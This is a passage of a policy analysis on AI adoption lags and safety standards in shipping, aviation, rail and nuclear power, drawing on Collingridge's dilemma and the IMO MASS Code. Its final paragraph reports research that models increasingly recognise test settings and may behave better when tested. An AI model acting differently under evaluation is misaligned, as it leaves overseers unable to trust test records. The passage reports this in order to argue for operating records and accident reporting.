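Todd's finding is therefore a reason to expect AI systems to become technically usable earlier than forecasters thought. It gives little reason to expect heavy industries to adopt them faster after that, unless better systems become profitable enough for owners to refit old equipment.

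### Which forecasts to change

The lag changes near-term forecasts of AI's total economic impact very little. In the United States, transport and warehousing, mining and utilities together produce roughly 6% of output, and shipping, aviation, rail, mines and nuclear plants are only part of that. If AI could cut costs by 5% across all three sectors, the difference between 80% and 20% adoption after ten years would be 0.18% of national output, or less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. The OECD's low scenario for AI's contribution to US growth is more than 20 times that.

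Most near-term forecasts also never included such savings, so a delay in achieving them doesn't lower those forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate of the work that AI could do starts from a measure designed with language models in mind, so steering a ship or driving a train barely counts in it. Even if Acemoglu's total included a full share from the sectors that produce 6% of output, and those sectors then adopted no AI, the gain would fall only from 0.66% to 0.62%.

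The lag most affects forecasts of automation in the physical industries. Someone who expects AI to be able to navigate any ship by 2028, and concludes that most navigators will have left the bridge by 2030, has ignored nearly all of the lag. Even on the fastest schedule estimated above, supervised navigation would not reach half the fleet until late 2034. The date when the technology works is also a poor guide to when pilots' jobs, railway costs or reactor staffing will change.

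The arrival of powerful AI hardly depends on its adoption in heavy industry. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later raised to about 75%. AI progressed that quickly while ships, aircraft and reactors had adopted almost no AI above the advisory level, so its progress can't have depended on adoption there. AI companies need a great deal of electricity, but a shortage of power stations is a different problem from slow approval of AI inside them.

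If powerful AI lets other sectors grow tenfold, a slow sector that makes up a tenth of output could hold back total output by about half, or by a third if workers can move into it. Forecasts of growth above 10% a year must therefore include an assumption about how fast regulated industries adopt AI, while forecasts of an extra 1% can leave it out. Jones adds that bottlenecks may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers forward, because faster growth requires improving nearly every link in the chain, while someone who wants to do harm with AI has to break only one.

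## When a safety standard can still change what is deployed

While AI decision systems are rare in heavy industry, a safety standard can influence most of what operators will eventually install. Once the systems are common, the standard has to require changes to working equipment, which costs more and meets more opposition. A standard can influence deployment from the time there is enough operating evidence to write a useful rule until operators have installed so much equipment that changing it costs too much.

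### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy. He argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

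Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, too much else depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that by then groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it and obstruct efforts to control it.

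Safety rules become harder to change after deployment mainly because owners rearrange other things around an AI system. A shipowner who has moved navigators ashore may order the next ship without cabins, and fewer people may train as deck officers. A later rule that put an officer back on board would then require new cabins and new officers. The number of machines in service doesn't by itself make a rule unaffordable, because correcting a fault on 10,000 ships costs about a hundred times as much as on 100 but also prevents about a hundred times as many accidents.

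The other half of the dilemma, early ignorance of a technology's effects, is less severe in heavy industry. Croy points out that people in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the first cars. An AI navigation system is more like the electric car. The effects of a collision are already known, and operating evidence can answer the remaining questions of how often the software will cause one and in what conditions.

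Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that without some forecast of the mistakes nobody can say how much to spend on it. But flexibility is sometimes cheap. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study for an ore carrier whose officers would leave the bridge empty only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. If a later rule forbade leaving the bridge empty, an officer could go back to it.

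### Measuring a standard's influence

A simple measure is the share of the eventual fleet that doesn't yet have the system on the day the standard becomes binding. On the logistic curve used earlier for the spread of a technology, that share is

U = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t - t0)))

where t is the binding date, and t0 and k are the curve's midpoint and steepness, as before.

Suppose 10,000 ships will eventually have a navigation system, 500 have it at the start of 2026, and the standard becomes binding at the start of 2032. These numbers are invented.

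| | Slow curve (k = 0.25) | Fast curve (k = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the eventual fleet has the system | Late 2037 | End of 2029 |
| Share without it at the start of 2032 | 81% | 17% |
| Share without it if the date slips to 2036 | 61% | 1% |

On the fast curve, a four-year slip uses up almost all the influence that remained.

We can use the same example to estimate how long a standard can still influence what is deployed. Suppose regulators want to know that the system causes a serious accident less than once in 1,000 ship-years. Under the 3/n rule, they need about 3,000 ship-years without a serious accident. The slow fleet would reach that total by autumn 2029, when 12% of its ships have the system, and the fast fleet by mid-2028, when 24% do. If the period of influence ends when half the fleet has the system, an arbitrary cut-off, it lasts about eight years for the slow fleet and a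 year and a half for the fast one.

The IMO has allowed four years for its binding code, from 2028 to 2032, which would fit into the slow period but not the fast one. When a technology spreads quickly, regulators have to draft rules while the evidence comes in, because if they wait for it they will be too late.

The measure treats ships that already have the system as lost to the standard, which is true only if the rule leaves them alone. If it also reaches a share r of them, its total reach is

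U + r(1 - U)

If the standard also covers half of the equipment already in service (r = 0.5), its reach in 2032 rises from 81% to 90% on the slow curve and from 17% to 59% on the fast one. The reach of a late standard therefore depends heavily on how it treats existing equipment.

### Exemptions for existing equipment

New ship rules often exempt existing ships. DNV describes a typical case, amendments to the code for gas carriers that the IMO is due to adopt in December 2026. They make interpretations that have accumulated since 2016 binding. They apply to ships contracted on or after 1 July 2028 or delivered on or after 1 July 2032. A carrier ordered in June 2028 and delivered before July 2032 stays under the old text for its whole life.

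Nobody has yet decided the cut-off for the binding MASS Code. If it followed the same pattern, an owner could order an autonomous ship in December 2031, take delivery in 2035 and run it until 2060 without having to meet the binding version.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date generally come under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that the Act doesn't define how large the change has to be.

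For learned systems, the definition of a significant change may matter more than the date. If retraining a network counts, the rule will apply to most active products within a year or two; otherwise, a supplier can retrain its system for decades under the exemption. But a strict definition also gives suppliers a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed. The changed product rule gave Boeing a comparable reason to keep the 737 MAX close to its 1967 design.

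A requirement to retrofit existing equipment avoids this problem, but governments tend to impose one only where they think the danger justifies the expense. The electronic chart rule covered existing tankers and large cargo ships but never existing cargo ships under 10,000 tons.

Software updates could make retrofits much cheaper. One corrected network can go to every ship that carries the old one, while changing lifeboats to meet a rule requires a shipyard. But an update can't add a camera that the ship doesn't have, and strictly speaking, retraining restarts the test count. If every update needs months of fresh approval, software retrofits lose much of their advantage over physical ones.

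The voluntary MASS Code gives flag states some control over updates. Certain updates trigger extra surveys, and IMO also expects owners to re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations whenever its software changes. Each re-evaluation gives the flag state a chance to apply newer expectations to an old ship.

### Rules from insurers, classification societies and buyers

Private bodies can set conditions years before a law does. IUMI, the marine insurers' association, says autonomous systems need industry standards, certification and classification before anyone can insure them. BIMCO's standard contract for managing autonomous ships came out two years before the voluntary Code.

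The best-documented case of a private rule that came first is the definitions proposed for the MASS Code. IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), a paper from the association of classification societies to the IMO's safety committee, describes how IACS listed the terms that needed defining, collected and compared the definitions already in use, and proposed wording. Its sources included IMO documents, an international vocabulary standard and the rules and guidelines of its member societies.

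The societies therefore had rules on the subject at least two years before the IMO adopted the voluntary Code, and about eight years before a binding one can take effect. The IMO could have rejected the proposed wording. But definitions determine which ships a code covers, so the rules IACS's members had already written for their customers gave them a say in the scope of the public ones.

Conditions set by insurers and customers can also reach existing ships faster than laws. Shipowners' mutual liability clubs renew their cover every February, so a club could require all its members to log near misses from the next renewal, with no exemption for older ships. Oil companies have similar power as customers, because they inspect tankers before chartering them and turn some away even though their certificates are in order.

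Insurers' standards are likely to protect insurers better than victims. In the earlier collision example, the liability limit leaves the coaster's owner with $3.5 million of unpaid damage. The container ship's insurer does not bear that loss, so it has less reason to pay to prevent it. Private rules can serve until a law is passed, but they are a poor substitute for one when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

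### Which comes first, the standard or wide use?

The table compares the dates now set for standards with the earlier estimates of when half of each industry will use the system.

| System | Standard | Half the industry uses it | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, advisory | None planned | 2–14 years after first sale | Wide use |
| Ships, supervised | Binding MASS Code, 2032 at the earliest | 2035–2053 | Probably the standard |
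| Ships, unattended | Binding MASS Code, 2032 at the earliest | After 2040, perhaps never | The standard |
| Aircraft, advisory (runway camera) | ED-324, due at the end of 2026 | 2034–2046 | The standard |
| Aircraft, supervised (camera landing) | No date, since ED-324 stops at less dangerous functions | 2042–2058 | Approval of each design |
| Aircraft, unattended | No date | After 2042, perhaps never | Approval of each design |
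| European main-line trains, supervised | EU sector rules, no date | 2031–2068 | Unclear |
| Nuclear plants, advisory document tools | None planned | By 2026 in the US | Wide use |
| Nuclear plants, supervised or unattended control | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, where they apply | Over 36 years, perhaps never | The standard |

The binding code has the least room to influence supervised ships. On the fastest schedule in the earlier estimates, owners equip 6% of the fleet each year from July 2026. A third of the fleet would have the system by the start of 2032, leaving 67% that the code could influence. If the code slips from 2032 to 2036, as some delegations suggested, that share falls to 43%. If owners wait for the code, it will reach nearly every ship. So far they seem closer to waiting, since the 500 orders for HiNAS Control amount to less than 0.5% of the world's merchant ships.

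Late standards are less of a problem in aviation because airlines can't legally use an unapproved landing system. Even without a general standard, an authority sets conditions for the first design. But those conditions, negotiated with one company, could become the standard by default.

### Why advisory systems are the likeliest to escape

Advisory systems have the shortest lag and face the fewest rules. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that most recent ventures in AI navigation offer only "assisted navigation", which supports the officers on the bridge. Such products could become standard equipment before anyone writes a rule about them.

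Commentators disagree about whether the MASS Code covers these systems. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, counts fully crewed ships with automated decision support among those the Code addresses. Shahbakhsh, in *Inside the MASS Code*, and Crossley both apply a narrower test of whether autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces the crew's functions.

That test is somewhat ambiguous. Under the Code, the actions that autonomous equipment determines for itself include gathering and analysing information. Read literally, this could cover a network that identifies nearby ships by itself and advises the officer. However, the Code applies only where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, and few flag states are likely to do so when an officer makes the decisions.

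The gap also limits the evidence for revising the rules, because crewed ships outside the Code contribute no reports to the experience-building phase. The U.S. Coast Guard expects that phase to show where the Code needs amending. If a detection system on one of these ships repeatedly misses wooden fishing boats and the officers learn to compensate, the people drafting the binding code may never hear about it.

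Advisory products also influence later systems. Kei, of the classification society ABS, recommends starting with decision support and adding autonomy as experience grows. This is sensible, but a supervised system may then keep the cameras, data formats and alarms of an advisory product that no authority reviewed for use in navigating a ship. Changing them at that point means changing equipment already installed on ships.

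The case for leaving advisory systems alone is that they are easy to correct. An officer can ignore bad advice, and an owner can switch the program off without hiring anybody. For most of these systems, a full approval process would cost more than it is worth. Requiring a record of what the system advised and what the officer did would cost far less and provide the missing evidence.

### Does the slow pace help or hurt?

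Some observers see the slow timetable as useful. Morgan calls the voluntary period regulatory learning rather than a delay. A ship ordered in 2026 may still be sailing in the 2050s, as Morgan points out, and a mistake in the binding code could last as long.

Others think slow rules keep good technology out. Panos Stavrakakis co-chairs the autonomous ships group at IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute. In its article *MASS Code*, he says the big question is the market and regulation, not technology. He also argues that rules prescribing particular equipment can be a barrier to safety as well as efficiency. The MASS Code itself avoids that by setting goals, but its approval procedure still takes time.

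The earlier liability example allows a rough comparison between the accidents a delay causes and those a better standard prevents. In that example, a navigation system cut each ship's yearly risk of a serious accident from 0.5% to 0.3%. If 10,000 ships will eventually have the system, delaying the whole adoption curve by one year causes about 20 extra accidents in total. Suppose the extra year also produces a better standard, and each ship built to it serves for 25 years. On the slow curve, the standard reaches 81% of the ships and makes up for the 20 accidents if it lowers the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.29%. On the fast curve, it reaches only 17% of the ships and has to lower the risk to about 0.25%.

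A year's delay is easy to justify when a technology is spreading slowly, if the year improves the standard. The standard won't improve if nobody collects evidence in the meantime. When the IMO stopped the trials of a single officer keeping watch at night, the wait produced almost no new knowledge for a quarter of a century.

The autonomous ship timetable could have the same weakness. If 20 ships sail under the voluntary Code throughout 2027 without a serious accident, a yearly accident rate as high as 15% per ship would still be plausible under the 3/n rule when drafting begins. If 500 crewed ships with assisted navigation also reported a year without a serious accident, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%, though their officers would have prevented some accidents. Kei also notes that the industry has no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation, and that standardised virtual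 tests could generate data for regulators. With the present scope of reporting, the delay is likely to produce much less evidence than it could. The IMO can still widen that scope when it designs the experience-building phase later this month.

### What fast industries can borrow

Most AI reaches offices, hospitals and software companies long before it reaches a ship's bridge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, a modern version of Collingridge's dilemma. Rules written too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

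A late safety standard can still have a large effect on hosted AI services if companies replace their models often. A standard for chatbots is already late on the simple measure, since more than a billion people use AI, but that measure assumes equipment that lasts. If companies replace their models every year, a rule that covers only new models would reach half of those in use within six months, compared with 12.5 years for a rule that covers only new ships to reach half the fleet. Models that people download and run themselves are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

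Heavy industries have little power to impose their standards on the developers of general-purpose models, who earn almost nothing from shipping or nuclear power. These industries are more useful as a source of methods. Levy and Perl propose borrowing aviation's practice of fixing an acceptable failure probability in advance. An authority would set that number and the conditions under which the system must meet it, and a statistical test would show whether it does. They argue that no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act, defines acceptable risk as a number. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system but also intend it for AI in lending and criminal justice.

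The approach works best for narrow systems such as braking cameras, which have a limited range of inputs and a clear definition of failure. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which accepts any text and can give answers that people disagree about whether to call harmful. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a request switched leading language models between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. Their method also covers only accidental errors, not the deliberate attacks that are a major concern for a public chatbot.

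Aviation's methods also depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in service. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how often it will fail in service, however many trials the record contains. Operating records would then be better evidence, and mandatory accident reporting and investigation may be the most useful practice that fast industries could take from aviation.
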